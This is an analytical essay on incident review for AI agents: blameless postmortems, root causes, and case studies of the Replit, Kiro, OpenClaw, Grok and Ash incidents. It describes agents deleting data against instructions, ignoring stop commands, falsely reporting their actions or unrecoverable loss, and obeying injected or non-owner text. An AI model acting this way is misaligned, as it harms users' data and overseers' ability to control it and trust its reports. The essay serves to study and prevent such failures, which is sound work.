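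*Unsafe at any AUC* applies the same reasoning to benchmarks. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how accurately a model sorts cases. Kroll and colleagues argue that scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment describe a component, while safety depends on the whole system of people, software and incentives. They consider good scores necessary but not enough to show that a system is safe. For example, Ash would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made only of crude attacks like Sam's failed attempts to manipulate it, yet it obeyed a document it had helped to write.

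Kroll and colleagues argue mainly from past disasters, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They have not measured whether systems methods reduce harm from AI. Their argument is strongest for failures like Ash's, where much of the danger came from connecting a fallible model to powerful tools and strangers. It is less useful for explaining why the model complied with one wording and refused another, which requires experiments on the model itself.

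### Ranking repairs instead of causes

Recommendations still need an order, because nobody can carry them all out at once. Hollnagel, in *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, suggests that people already choose causes partly by what they can repair. He writes that a "good" cause fits the current norms for explanations, points clearly to a known part of the system, and can be addressed at an acceptable cost. If the cost of a repair already influences which cause people name, it would be more honest to rank the repairs openly and leave the causes unranked.

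Leveson separates causes into three levels, which could be used to rank them. The lowest level is the events themselves, such as the removals. The middle level is the conditions that led directly to them, including the live link and Ash's obedience. The top level is systemic factors, such as nobody having a duty to check who could change an agent's rules. She argues that repairs at the top level have the broadest effect, because the same weakness can lead to many different losses. That is plausible, but such repairs tend to be slow, and an owner whose agent is removing people today needs something quicker.

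For each party, a reviewer could order the repairs by three considerations:

1. Would the repair have stopped this harm even if the language model made the same mistake again?
2. How many other harms would it prevent?
3. How soon could the party put it in place?

Chris's first fix would probably be the approval requirement. It is quick and does not rely on Ash's judgement, although it would not have stopped the manipulative emails to Flux. The protected rules file would come second. It could have prevented both the emails and the removals, but only if Ash took its rules from nowhere else. OpenClaw's developers and the model provider would have their own lists of fixes, which they could start on without waiting for Chris.

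Such a ranking does not identify a primary cause, because the order would change if Chris had a month instead of an hour, while the causes of the incident would stay the same. Someone may still copy the top line into a field marked "primary cause". Reviewers can make this less likely by writing each recommendation as an instruction to a named person. For example, "Chris to require approval for removals" is harder to mistake for a cause than "missing approval step".

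## What does a blameless postmortem change?

Putting a person's name beside a repair can look like an accusation. If Chris expects punishment for leaving Ash able to remove people, Chris may say little about why that seemed reasonable at the time. Many software companies try to avoid this by writing a blameless postmortem, an incident review that assumes people acted reasonably given what they knew and looks for conditions that the company should change.

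### What goes into one

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's book on running large online services, advises teams to decide in advance which events will require a postmortem. Common triggers are downtime that users notice, any data loss, emergency action by the engineer on duty, a slow recovery, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to find the problem. Ash's removals might have met only the last trigger, if nobody knew about them until a removed member complained. Someone who runs agents could add triggers, such as an action on a non-owner's orders or a report from the agent that contradicts the logs.

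Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an invented outage. After someone finds a lost Shakespeare sonnet, traffic to a Shakespeare search service jumps 88-fold. Users search for a word that appears in none of the known works, and each failed search takes up a little of a limited resource and never releases it. The service goes down for 66 minutes. The postmortem lists the trigger (the sudden traffic exposed a hidden bug) separately from the root causes (the heavy load combined with the leak). It lists nine actions, each with an owner, a status and a type, such as "prevent" or "mitigate". Under "Where we got lucky", the engineers note that the server logs contained evidence of the leak.

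*Learning from Failure at Etsy*, the engineer John Allspaw's blog repost of his 2012 essay for the online marketplace, explains why postmortems leave out blame. Engineers who expect punishment withhold details, so managers learn less about how people really do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and more errors follow. Etsy therefore let engineers describe what they did, observed, expected and assumed without fear of punishment. Allspaw thought they were still accountable, because they also had to help make the company safer.

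Google has rewarded such openness. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his software release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. Colleagues applauded him and gave him two bonuses for rolling it back quickly.

### Is there a root cause to record?

Google's postmortem form keeps a field for root causes, and its reviewers ask whether the root cause was "sufficiently deep". The physician Richard Cook rejects the term in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argues that complex systems always contain flaws, but their defences stop most of them from doing harm. An accident needs several flaws together, each necessary but not sufficient alone, so no single one is the cause. In his view, people name a root cause because they need something specific to blame. Allspaw made a similar argument about software in *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012),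 adding that engineers tend to look for the one place where a person touched something.

Cook's premise is too strong, because when an accident is overdetermined, no single factor is necessary. Under his argument, a reviewer can still choose one factor for a stated purpose, but can't present that choice as a discovery about the accident.

The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds, since Google's sample postmortem lists a combination of factors in its root-cause field. The disagreement matters more when a form accepts only one cause.

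### Repeated "why" questions

A footnote in Google's sample recommends the "5 Whys", a method of asking why a failure happened, then asking "why?" about each answer. Allspaw thinks engineers should abandon it. Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014) describes a server that fails because an engineer used part of the software wrongly. The engineer did not know how to use it, and the last answer is that a manager provided too little training. Each question follows only from the previous answer, so the reviewer misses everything else that mattered at that step. The answers also shift from what happened to who was at fault.

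The same method can lead two reviewers of the worked case to different root causes:

| Question | One reviewer's answer | Another reviewer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Ash remove members? | The constitution listed them as banned | Ash could remove people without approval |
| Why was that? | Ash treated the page as its own rules | Nobody had added an approval step |
| Why was that? | Ash had agreed to write it with Negev | OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default |
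| Why was that? | The model tends to satisfy whoever is asking | The developers expected one trusted operator |

Every answer is plausible, yet one chain ends with the company that trained the model and the other with OpenClaw's developers.

Allspaw prefers to ask how the event unfolded. The interviewer listens to each person's story, repeats it back, picks out the critical moments, and works out what the person noticed, expected and tried to do at each one. The idea has a long history in aviation. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker credits it to Fitts and Jones, who in 1947 tried to understand why people's errors made sense in their circumstances. Dekker calls human error a symptom of failure and thinks an inquiry should start with the error.

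A reviewer who asks "how" still has to decide where to stop. A reviewer who prefers to ask "why" could also avoid the worst of the problem by following up every answer, which turns the chain into a branching tree. Allspaw goes further and argues that reviewers construct causes rather than find them. Reviewers do construct the stopping point, but they can find out by running a replay whether Ash removes fewer people when the list of bans is missing.

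### When the actor is an agent

Promising not to punish a model is pointless because it has no job to lose, but the people around it still have reasons to keep quiet. Chris knows why the channel was open, a user may have noticed odd behaviour the week before, and an engineer at the model's developer may remember a worrying test. The assumption of good intentions should cover all of them, but not an outside attacker. Negev is an unusual case, because researchers in the study had been asked to try to break the agents.

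An agent can answer questions about what it did, but its answers may be wrong. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash declared "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times and kept replying. In another episode, an agent called Mira moved a file at a researcher's request. A second agent, Doug, described the request as social engineering, an attempt to manipulate someone into giving access. Mira then wrote that it had become comfortable with small requests and had learned its lesson. An engineer might say the same in a good postmortem, but nothing in the exchange shows that Mira moved the file for that reason.

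Accusations can also influence what an agent writes. After Ash published researchers' names without consent, a researcher rejected each of its attempts to make amends, and Ash offered larger and larger concessions. If a reviewer asked Ash accusing questions, it might confess to whatever they implied. Neutral wording is therefore useful even when nobody can punish the agent being questioned.

Allspaw advises interviewers to hear a person's story before showing them any data that might "refresh" their memory. With an agent, the reviewer should instead start with the logs and treat the agent's explanation as a hypothesis to test. The logs may have gaps. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring agents, warns that a web page with an injected instruction may have changed or disappeared since the incident. It expects investigators to fill in some missing data, and in a good postmortem,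 they would mark those parts as guesses. Public databases are unlikely to help because contributions are voluntary and usually leave out the agent's written reasoning, as Ezell and colleagues point out.

### "The model made a mistake"

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant built on OpenClaw. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected useful content. The language model turned the error messages into an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest, and every automated test passed.

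Wu concludes that the model did what its training had prepared it to do, which was to write fluently about whatever it received. The failure lay in the software that gave it error messages as content, so the repair is to keep error messages out of the model's input. It would have been easy to close the inquiry with "the model hallucinated", but that explanation suggests no repair beyond hoping for a better model.

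Inquiries have often stopped at "human error" and advised people to be more careful. The equivalent for an agent is adding a line to its instructions telling it not to do that again. That might help Ash a little, but probably not against someone as persistent as Negev.

The comparison with people is imperfect because a developer can retrain a model and give every user the new version, whereas Google's chapter argues that nobody can "fix" people. A finding about the model is worth recording if it is specific enough to test. For example, a reviewer might suspect that the model is more likely to obey text edited into a document it helped write than the same text in a stranger's document.

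Wu's form makes it harder to name the model as the only cause, because it has entries for a trigger, an "amplifier" and a "concealer". The amplifier is the design flaw that spread the problem, and the concealer is the lack of something that would have revealed it. For Ash, the trigger might be Negev's request to enforce the bans, the amplifier Ash's power to remove people in a shared channel, and the concealer the lack of any warning when Ash's rules changed. The failures Wu describes went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and people looking at the output caught about 70% of them. Wu therefore wants every report to state how long a failure went unnoticed and who spotted it.

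### Can a company hide behind it?

A promise not to blame anyone can wrongly protect the company that deployed the agent. If that company writes the only account of a failure and assumes that everyone acted reasonably, a customer who lost data may never learn that the company ignored a warning. Allspaw quotes Leveson's observation that investigators may choose a root cause because it is politically acceptable, and leave out events that would embarrass the organisation or its contractors. Listing several causes instead of one root cause would not solve this, because an author can also leave an embarrassing factor off a list.

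An employer promises its staff a blameless postmortem so that they will talk. That promise doesn't bind the customer, who can still complain, sue or go to a regulator.

Some hospitals use a more discriminating approach called just culture. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who wrote an influential paper on it, explains the idea in AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). He distinguishes three kinds of behaviour:

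- Human error is inadvertent, such as drifting over the speed limit.
- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that seems justified, such as a nurse skipping an identity check because she thinks she knows the patient.
- Reckless behaviour means choosing to put others in danger, as a drunk driver does.

Marx recommends coaching and better system design for at-risk behaviour, and thinks punishment is appropriate only for recklessness. He bases the response on the choice rather than the outcome, so a reckless person who harms nobody should face the same response as one who harms someone. He contrasts this with hospitals that ignore a dangerous act until it hurts someone, then punish whoever touched the patient last.

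Marx was describing individuals, but the categories also suit organisations that deploy agents. An owner who does not realise that an agent can act without approval makes an error. An owner who turns approvals off because they are a nuisance takes a shortcut. A company that has been clearly warned but still lets strangers direct an agent with power over customers' records is reckless. The researchers who deployed Ash also knew about the exposure, but they used isolated virtual machines and wanted to find out what would go wrong.

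The weak point of just culture is that the boundary depends on local habits. Marx says doctors on their rounds follow handwashing rules only about half the time, and hospitals accept it, although outsiders might call it reckless. If most companies let agents act without approval, that too could come to seem normal, and a regulator or insurer might have to set a stricter standard.

Another solution is to separate learning from liability. US law keeps the air-accident board's reports out of damages suits. According to Marx, patients in New Zealand who are harmed by a medical error claim compensation from a national scheme, and anyone who thinks a doctor was reckless complains to the regulator. A company's internal postmortem may have no such protection, so the company's lawyers may want it to reveal as little as possible.

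### One record for both purposes

Learning and liability depend on the same facts, but people in a dispute have little reason to trust a log that their opponents could have edited. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a record that the operator, suppliers, insurer and regulator could all check. They designed it for groups of robots and software agents that AI models command. Each message includes its sender's digital signature, references to the messages the sender is acting on, and the intended effect. The system seals messages in batches so that anyone can detect later changes.

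When something goes wrong, the software first discards commands whose effects never reached the harm. It grades the rest using Halpern's modified definition of an actual cause. Let $X^*$ be a minimal set of messages whose change would have prevented the harm, and $W^*$ the messages that the analysis has to hold at their actual values. Each message in $X^*$ then gets the score

$$\rho=\frac{1}{|X^*|+|W^*|}$$

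If either of two commands alone would have caused the harm, $X^*$ contains both and $W^*$ is empty, so each command scores $1/2$, as on Chockler and Halpern's scale. The software then reruns the incident to check that changing the supposed cause would have reduced the risk.

The verdict on each party follows the four elements of negligence law: the party's duties, whether it broke them, whether its conduct contributed to the outcome, and how serious the harm was. A party can therefore break a duty without affecting the outcome, or contribute to the harm while meeting every duty.

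Du and Chen tested Audita on agents that worked together on school mathematics problems, with planted faults. They measured each method's error as the distance between its allocation of responsibility and the correct one, where 0 is perfect. A language model asked to name the culprit had an average error of 0.589, Shapley values had 0.223, and the version of Audita that never saw the right answers had 0.159. In 138 of 145 failures, the agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with the agent whose duty was to combine the answers correctly.

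This comparison favours Audita because Du and Chen used the same kind of duties to define the correct allocation. Without its rules about duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408, which was higher than the error for Shapley values.

The second test used a simulated robot facility, with incident types based on 42 public accident records. Audita recovered the planted responsibility exactly. It blamed no one in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, while language models always named someone, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. A model asked to draft a postmortem may therefore blame someone who was not at fault. When Du and Chen forged entries in unsigned logs, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials. Forged entries did not change the verdict when the log was signed.

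When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causes the same, the finding of fault flipped in 69.8% of cases. Anyone who assigns fault therefore needs to state which duties they assumed.

Audita's strongest guarantees hold only if investigators can rerun the system exactly and have a record of everything that influenced the agents. On ordinary logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models. In the worked case, signatures could have exposed someone posing as Chris, but Negev's edits to the web page would not have been recorded unless Ash had logged each version it read.

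Audita is also in some tension with blamelessness, because it can grade human supervisors as well as agents, and a supervisor who knows that an insurer will read the verdict has a reason to say less. It would be safer to use the same certified logs for the postmortem and the liability process, but to use interviews only in the postmortem and findings of fault only in the liability process.

### Do blameless reviews work?

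Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages. In a later chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, it says its experience shows that blamelessness makes systems more reliable. This is useful evidence from people who have run many reviews, but it doesn't include a comparison with similar teams that assign blame, and Google does many other things to prevent outages.

For 15 incidents, Wu checked whether the automated rules already in place had prevented the failure and whether the rules added afterwards would block a repeat. The earlier rules had prevented none, while the later ones would block 87%. The zero is almost inevitable, because Wu studied only failures that had already got past the earlier rules. The 87% is more informative, but it supports turning lessons into automated rules, which a team could also do after a review that assigned blame. Wu and an AI assistant ran the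 system, wrote the postmortems and classified the incidents.

Wu also found that preventing repeats did not stop new silent failures, which kept appearing at a roughly constant rate and in a new form each time. This fits Cook's view that an identical accident is already very unlikely, because the combination of hidden flaws keeps changing. That view probably applies less well to agents that share a model, since an attack that worked on one copy may work on thousands. Cook also warns that remedies can complicate a system and so create new ways for it to fail.

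A better test would compare similar teams and count both repeated incidents and the near misses that staff report. Reports alone could mislead, because people who feel free to speak will report more, which makes their team look worse. Even without such a test, it is plausible that fear keeps people quiet, but a company can't infer from this how much safer a blameless review will make its agents.

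### A blameless account of the worked case

A postmortem of the removals could use most of Google's fields and add Wu's question about what hid the problem. Points that still need checking stay in the record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | In February 2026, Ash removed members from a Discord server at the request of a non-owner, Negev. |
| Impact | Several people, including Natalie Shapira, lost access. To check: how many, and for how long. |
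| Trigger | Negev asked Ash to enforce a list of bans in its constitution. |
| Contributing factors | Ash had broad tools in a channel shared with non-owners. It agreed to write the constitution with Negev and kept a link to a page that Negev could edit. Negev added the bans, and Ash treated them as its own rules. No approval step came before the removals. |
| Why it made sense at the time | The researchers had opened the channel to test the agents. Ash's memory linked to the page as its constitution, and Chris had told Ash that the server was its own. To check: whether Chris wrote this before the removals. |
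| What hid the problem | Ash refused about half of the constitution's instructions, but complied after Negev reworded them. To check: whether Chris knew about the refusals. |
| Where we got lucky | GitHub kept earlier versions of the page, and the agents ran on isolated machines. |

Cook observes that organisations often leave matters ambiguous, and that the people doing the work resolve the ambiguity by acting. If nobody had written down who governed the server, Ash resolved a similar ambiguity by enforcing the bans.

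| Action | Type | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save Ash's memory file, the chat and every version of the page | Process | Chris | Before any repair |
| Suspend Ash's power to remove people, and restore the members | Mitigate | Chris | Same day |
| Check whether Jarvis saved the link that Ash sent it | Mitigate | Jarvis's owner | Same day |
| Require approval for future removals | Prevent | Chris | Before restoring the power |
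| Send Chris an alert when Ash refuses the same person twice | Prevent | Chris | Within a week |

If a database stored only the label "prompt injection", the record would omit Ash's refusals. They were an early sign that someone was testing Ash's limits, and the last action depends on them. The label "authority confusion" would omit them too, because it describes only the occasions when Ash obeyed.

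## How have real agent incident reports assigned the cause?

Ash's removals are unusually well documented because the people who attacked Ash were also studying it. When an agent does damage in ordinary use, the public accounts come from its owner, the company that sells it, journalists and incident databases. These accounts often agree on most of the events but name different causes, and some of the people who write them have money or a reputation at stake.

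### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live records of a customer, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He had spent nine days building an app with the agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies during a code freeze, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. It then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data.

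SaaStr lists five problems and calls the agent's direct access to the production database the biggest. The others are the broken code freeze, the false report about recovery, the agent's lack of access to Replit's backup documentation, and the absence of a mode for planning without changing anything. SaaStr also accepts some of the blame, because no one there had considered that different versions of the app would share one database.

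Other parties assigned the cause differently. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked in response to empty queries, according to Fortune (2025). The technology news site The Stack reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable and began rolling out separate databases for development and production. The Stack's writer thought Lemkin was partly at fault for believing the agent, since Replit's quick-start guide explained how to return a project to an earlier state.

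Entries in two incident databases identify the AI system as the cause. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, an automatic classifier recorded "AI" as the main cause. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes a permanent loss of data to the coding assistant, although SaaStr, which owned the data, got it back. The OECD does not treat the monitor's entries as its official views.

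| Who named the cause | Cause | Rule the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It "panicked" and broke its instructions | Closest to the agent's decision |
| SaaStr | Direct access to the production database | Largest in effect |
| Masad | The shared database, judging by his first repair | Most worth fixing |
| The Stack | Lemkin's failure to check the documentation | What the user could have controlled |
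| AI Incident Database and OECD | The AI system | Closest to the harm |

For someone who wants to prevent another deletion, the shared database is the best choice of primary cause. The harm disappeared when researchers removed the shared database from their rebuilt version, and Replit could remove it from the real product. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database, while the published app uses a separate one. The broken code freeze also passes the but-for test, since the agent would have deleted nothing if it had obeyed. But SaaStr doubted that Replit's planned changes would enforce a freeze, so naming the agent's disobedience would have pointed to a problem with no quick fix.

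The false report about recovery cannot have caused the deletion, because it came afterward. The report does matter if the harm being explained is the time SaaStr spent without its data, since Lemkin nearly gave up on a possible recovery because of it. The Stack's criticism of Lemkin also concerns this later harm. A reviewer who files everything under "Replit database deletion" would therefore mix the causes of two different harms.

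"Panicked" has the least support, yet SaaStr repeats it in its explanation of the shared database. The agent wrote the word afterwards, in reply to an unhappy customer. Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt this incident in their ROGUE-AI project, found that agents often get much simpler facts about themselves wrong. In 77 of the 136 test sessions in which Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm. Outsiders also cannot check what the agent had seen before it deleted the records, because Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of prompts.

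### Amazon, Kiro and the access controls

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions.

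Both accounts could be true. Amazon didn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account could be right even if the access controls were wrong. Kiro chose to delete the environment, and a role with too much access allowed it to. The Financial Times named the cause closest to the harm, while Amazon named an earlier one that its engineers could have controlled.

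Amazon went further when it told reporters it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. That would be right if an engineer with the same access and task had been about as likely to delete the environment. Amazon's statement gives no evidence for this. If most engineers would have made a smaller change, Kiro's involvement raised the risk, even though the access controls were also at fault.

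The newspaper's version also has gaps. Its sources were anonymous, and the public accounts do not describe Kiro's instructions or what it saw before acting. Wang and colleagues had to guess these details in their cloud-operations version of the incident, and they could not get any model to repeat the deletion. It is therefore unclear whether Kiro's choice was strange or the obvious one for its task.

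A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention. This points to a third cause, which is that nobody had to approve the agent's actions before it took them. Amazon's repairs support this, because the company also made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, when correcting the role would have been enough if the role had been the whole problem.

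Amazon has an interest in how the cause is assigned because, as GeekWire notes, it sells agentic tools to its cloud customers. An engineer's mistake is less damaging to that business than an agent's. Amazon may still be right, but a reviewer should record who made each claim and not enter "user error" in the cause field as a settled finding.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after outages of Amazon's retail site. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI. It attributed that incident to an engineering team's error, which the company's systems had allowed to spread too far.

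The reason for the deletion is not public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it was an honest correction or an attempt to hide something embarrassing. An incident record would be more useful if reviewers kept every factor they considered and wrote down why they rejected some.

### The assistant that lost its instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw assistant to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she approved, but it deleted more than 200 emails.

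Yue blamed compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit within what the model can process. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she wrote that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the assistant lost her original instruction.

The assistant gave a different explanation, writing "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) also describes a malfunction in which the agent ignored a critical safety rule.

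The two explanations call for different repairs. If compaction removed the rule, OpenClaw's developers could store standing rules where compaction doesn't affect them, but that would help little if the assistant still had the rule and broke it. Yue's explanation is more plausible, because the assistant wrote its confession after she had complained that it was deleting emails without her approval, and it could have worked out the rule from her complaint.

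Compaction does not explain why the assistant kept running commands after Yue told it to stop. Screenshots on Willison's weblog show that she sent stop messages at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., after it had begun, so the loss of the earlier instruction cannot be why they had no effect. Perhaps the software did not pass them to the model until it had finished what it was doing. Whatever the reason, Yue could not stop the assistant from her phone, which made the harm worse, and she had to run to her computer to shut the program down.

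Yue also named her earlier decision to trust the assistant with her real inbox as a cause. Fortune (2026) reports that she called this a "rookie mistake", since the assistant had worked for weeks only on a smaller test inbox. That decision was the earliest point she could have controlled. A reviewer looking for the missing safeguard would instead choose the assistant's ability to delete emails without an approval step outside the model, because such a step would have protected the inbox even after compaction.

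Another user suggested that other instructions might have told the assistant to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Few public accounts of agent incidents record an unanswered question like this, although it can show the next investigator where to look. Compaction also does not always lead to deletions. In Wang and colleagues' rebuilt version, GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 33 sessions.

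### The theft from Grok's wallet

In May 2026 an attacker stole three billion units of DRB, a cryptocurrency token. The tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, were in a wallet linked to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankrbot, an agent run by the company Bankr, could make payments from that wallet in response to posts from the account. Without obtaining the wallet's private keys, the attacker got Grok to post a payment instruction, which Bankrbot carried out.

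BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr attributed the loss to a prompt injection that made Grok issue the instruction. Bankr's founder also disclosed that the developers had mistakenly left out a block on replies from Grok when they rewrote Bankrbot. An earlier version had included the block to stop one language model from injecting instructions into another.

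CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* calls the incident a control failure. It argues that a model can work normally while the surrounding system gives its output too much authority. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) mentions both prompt injection and weak wallet permissions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes the events without classifying their cause.

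All these causes pass the but-for test if the accounts are accurate. Without the attacker's message, Grok would not have published the instruction. With the old block in place, Bankrbot would not have acted on it. A limit on who could receive money, or how much, could also have stopped the payment. The rules pick different factors from this list:

- The cause closest to Grok's decision is the injected text.
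- The cause closest to the harm is Bankrbot's payment, with no limit or human approval to stop it.
- The earliest point that Bankr could have controlled was probably its decision to create a wallet automatically for every X account that dealt with Bankrbot, including one run by a chatbot.
- For Bankr, the cause most worth fixing was the missing block, which it quickly replaced with a stricter one.

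This is the clearest public case of prompt injection combined with authority confusion, and the two affected different agents. Grok followed a stranger's text, and Bankrbot then treated Grok's post as an order from someone entitled to spend the money. Bankrbot identified the account correctly, since under Bankr's rules whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. The confusion came from the rule's assumption that a post from an account expresses its owner's wishes, which is a poor assumption for a chatbot that answers strangers in public.

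A record that named only "prompt injection" would direct attention to Grok. Wang and colleagues reproduced Grok's part of the incident only with an older, smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that current models no longer make this mistake. But a better chatbot would not restore Bankr's missing block, and the next attacker might still find wording that works.

People also disagreed about the attacker. Bankr announced that 80% of the funds had come back. The DRB Task Force, a group involved with the token, called the incident outright theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after people discovered who he was. His choice to steal would matter more to a criminal court than any flaw in the software, but it is the least useful cause on the list for Bankr's engineers because they cannot fix it.

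Another payment incident shows that similar outcomes can have different causes. In February 2026 a wallet agent sent tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to a stranger who had posted a sad story on X. Wang and colleagues describe the hazard as an amount in the wrong unit, since the agent had meant to send a small tip, though a reader of the headlines might suspect manipulation. A stranger received the money in both incidents, but protection against injected instructions would not have helped in the second.

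### When people or the test environment were at fault

Sometimes the first report names the wrong actor. Wang and colleagues checked the sources of a news story whose headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, and found that the broadcaster's own investigation had blamed human error. The Kiro dispute is different because an agent apparently did act in the incident that Amazon attributed to "user error".

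"Human error" identifies the cause closest to the harm but does not explain why one person's mistake could destroy a whole season. The earliest cause anyone could have controlled might have been that person's access or the lack of a usable backup.

Errors in the details are much more common than errors about who or what was at fault. Wang and colleagues corrected the records of 76 of the 253 incidents they collected, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name. Sources contradicted only two records, including that of the Swedish incident, and the team could not confirm another seven.

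AI companies can investigate their own incidents more thoroughly because they have the transcripts and can rerun the model. Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity tests, described earlier, effectively divides the cause between the environment (the mistaken internet access), the instructions (which left room to assume that attacking a real company was allowed) and the model (its bias towards continuing the task). These causes suggest different repairs: closing the connection, stating the limits of the task and changing the training, respectively.

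Anthropic, like Amazon, had a conflict of interest because it was judging its own product. But it withdrew its first explanation of one incident when reruns didn't support it. Outsiders can give more weight to a company's stated cause if the company has run a test that could have shown that cause was wrong.

A catalogue that gives each incident one label cannot record such a division. Wang and colleagues place 30 incidents in AI companies' test environments and label 21 of them "goal overreach", meaning that the agent left its assigned scope. That label would be accurate for an agent that attacked a real company during a test, but would omit the mistaken internet connection. The most widely reported incident in their catalogue also began in a company's tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without an attacker directing them.

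### What the ROGUE-AI catalogue counts

Wang and colleagues found 199 incidents that met their criteria and labelled 82 of them (41%) "untrusted instruction", the cause behind prompt injection. This was by far the largest category, but it combines attacks that researchers demonstrated with harm that people actually suffered.

| Type of evidence | Incidents | Labelled prompt injection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
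| Researchers' demonstrations on real products | 89 | 76 | 85% |
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| AI companies' tests and threat reports | 38 | 4 | 11% |
| All | 199 | 82 | 41% |

The total therefore depends on how much researchers publish. If they had published another 89 demonstrations with the same mix of causes, prompt injection would have risen to 55% of the catalogue, even with no additional people harmed.

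Among the 72 incidents with harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker. The most common labels were "wrong target" (23 incidents), "unchecked authority" (21), "goal overreach" (10) and "instruction disregard" (7). The Replit deletion and Yue's lost emails are much more typical of this group than the theft from Grok's wallet.

The catalogue may understate the harm from prompt injection. Companies often fix a flaw after researchers demonstrate it, which may prevent a real attack that would otherwise have entered the catalogue. Some attacks are also hard to detect, since an owner soon notices that a database is missing but may never learn that someone copied it. The demonstrated injections disclosed private data in 44 cases, while the most common harm in the wild was data loss, which occurred in 32 of the 72 incidents.

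The share of incidents involving an attacker or adversary fell from 79% in 2025 (50 of 63) to 43% in the first ten months of 2026 (59 of 136), mainly because incidents without an adversary rose from 13 to 77. More people were using agents for real work, which could explain much of the increase, but the catalogue does not record how many agents were running, so readers cannot tell how much of it came from greater use and how much from greater risk.

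The labelling rule, which favours the cause closest to the agent's decision, also affects the figures. If Wang and colleagues had labelled each incident by the earliest point the owner could have controlled, many of the 62 incidents would probably have moved to a category such as "too much access".

The catalogue also excludes incidents in which the agent made no harmful decision, such as those caused by a failure of the company's own infrastructure. That is sensible for a study of agents' decisions. But the counts omit purely human errors, like the one at the Swedish broadcaster, so nobody can use them to tell whether agents or people cause more harm.

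### A second catalogue with a different answer

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues compiled, has 487 records from 2022 to 2026. It classifies 92 of them as safety failures, meaning that no adversary triggered them. Safety failures make up 19% of all records but 47% of the 184 in which someone suffered real harm. Researchers' demonstrations and privately reported vulnerabilities account for 285 records but only five cases of real harm.

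Kumar and colleagues distinguish strictly between demonstrations and incidents that caused real harm. They count the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's office assistant as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, even though a paper they cite calls it a real-world exploit. A single research website supplied 75 of the registry's 336 records in which an agent based on generative AI acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm.

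Those 336 records make the fairest comparison with ROGUE-AI because they exclude self-driving cars and cases in which the AI system was only a target. Of the 81 records that involved real harm, 34 (42%) were safety failures without an adversary, compared with 62 of 72 (86%) in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

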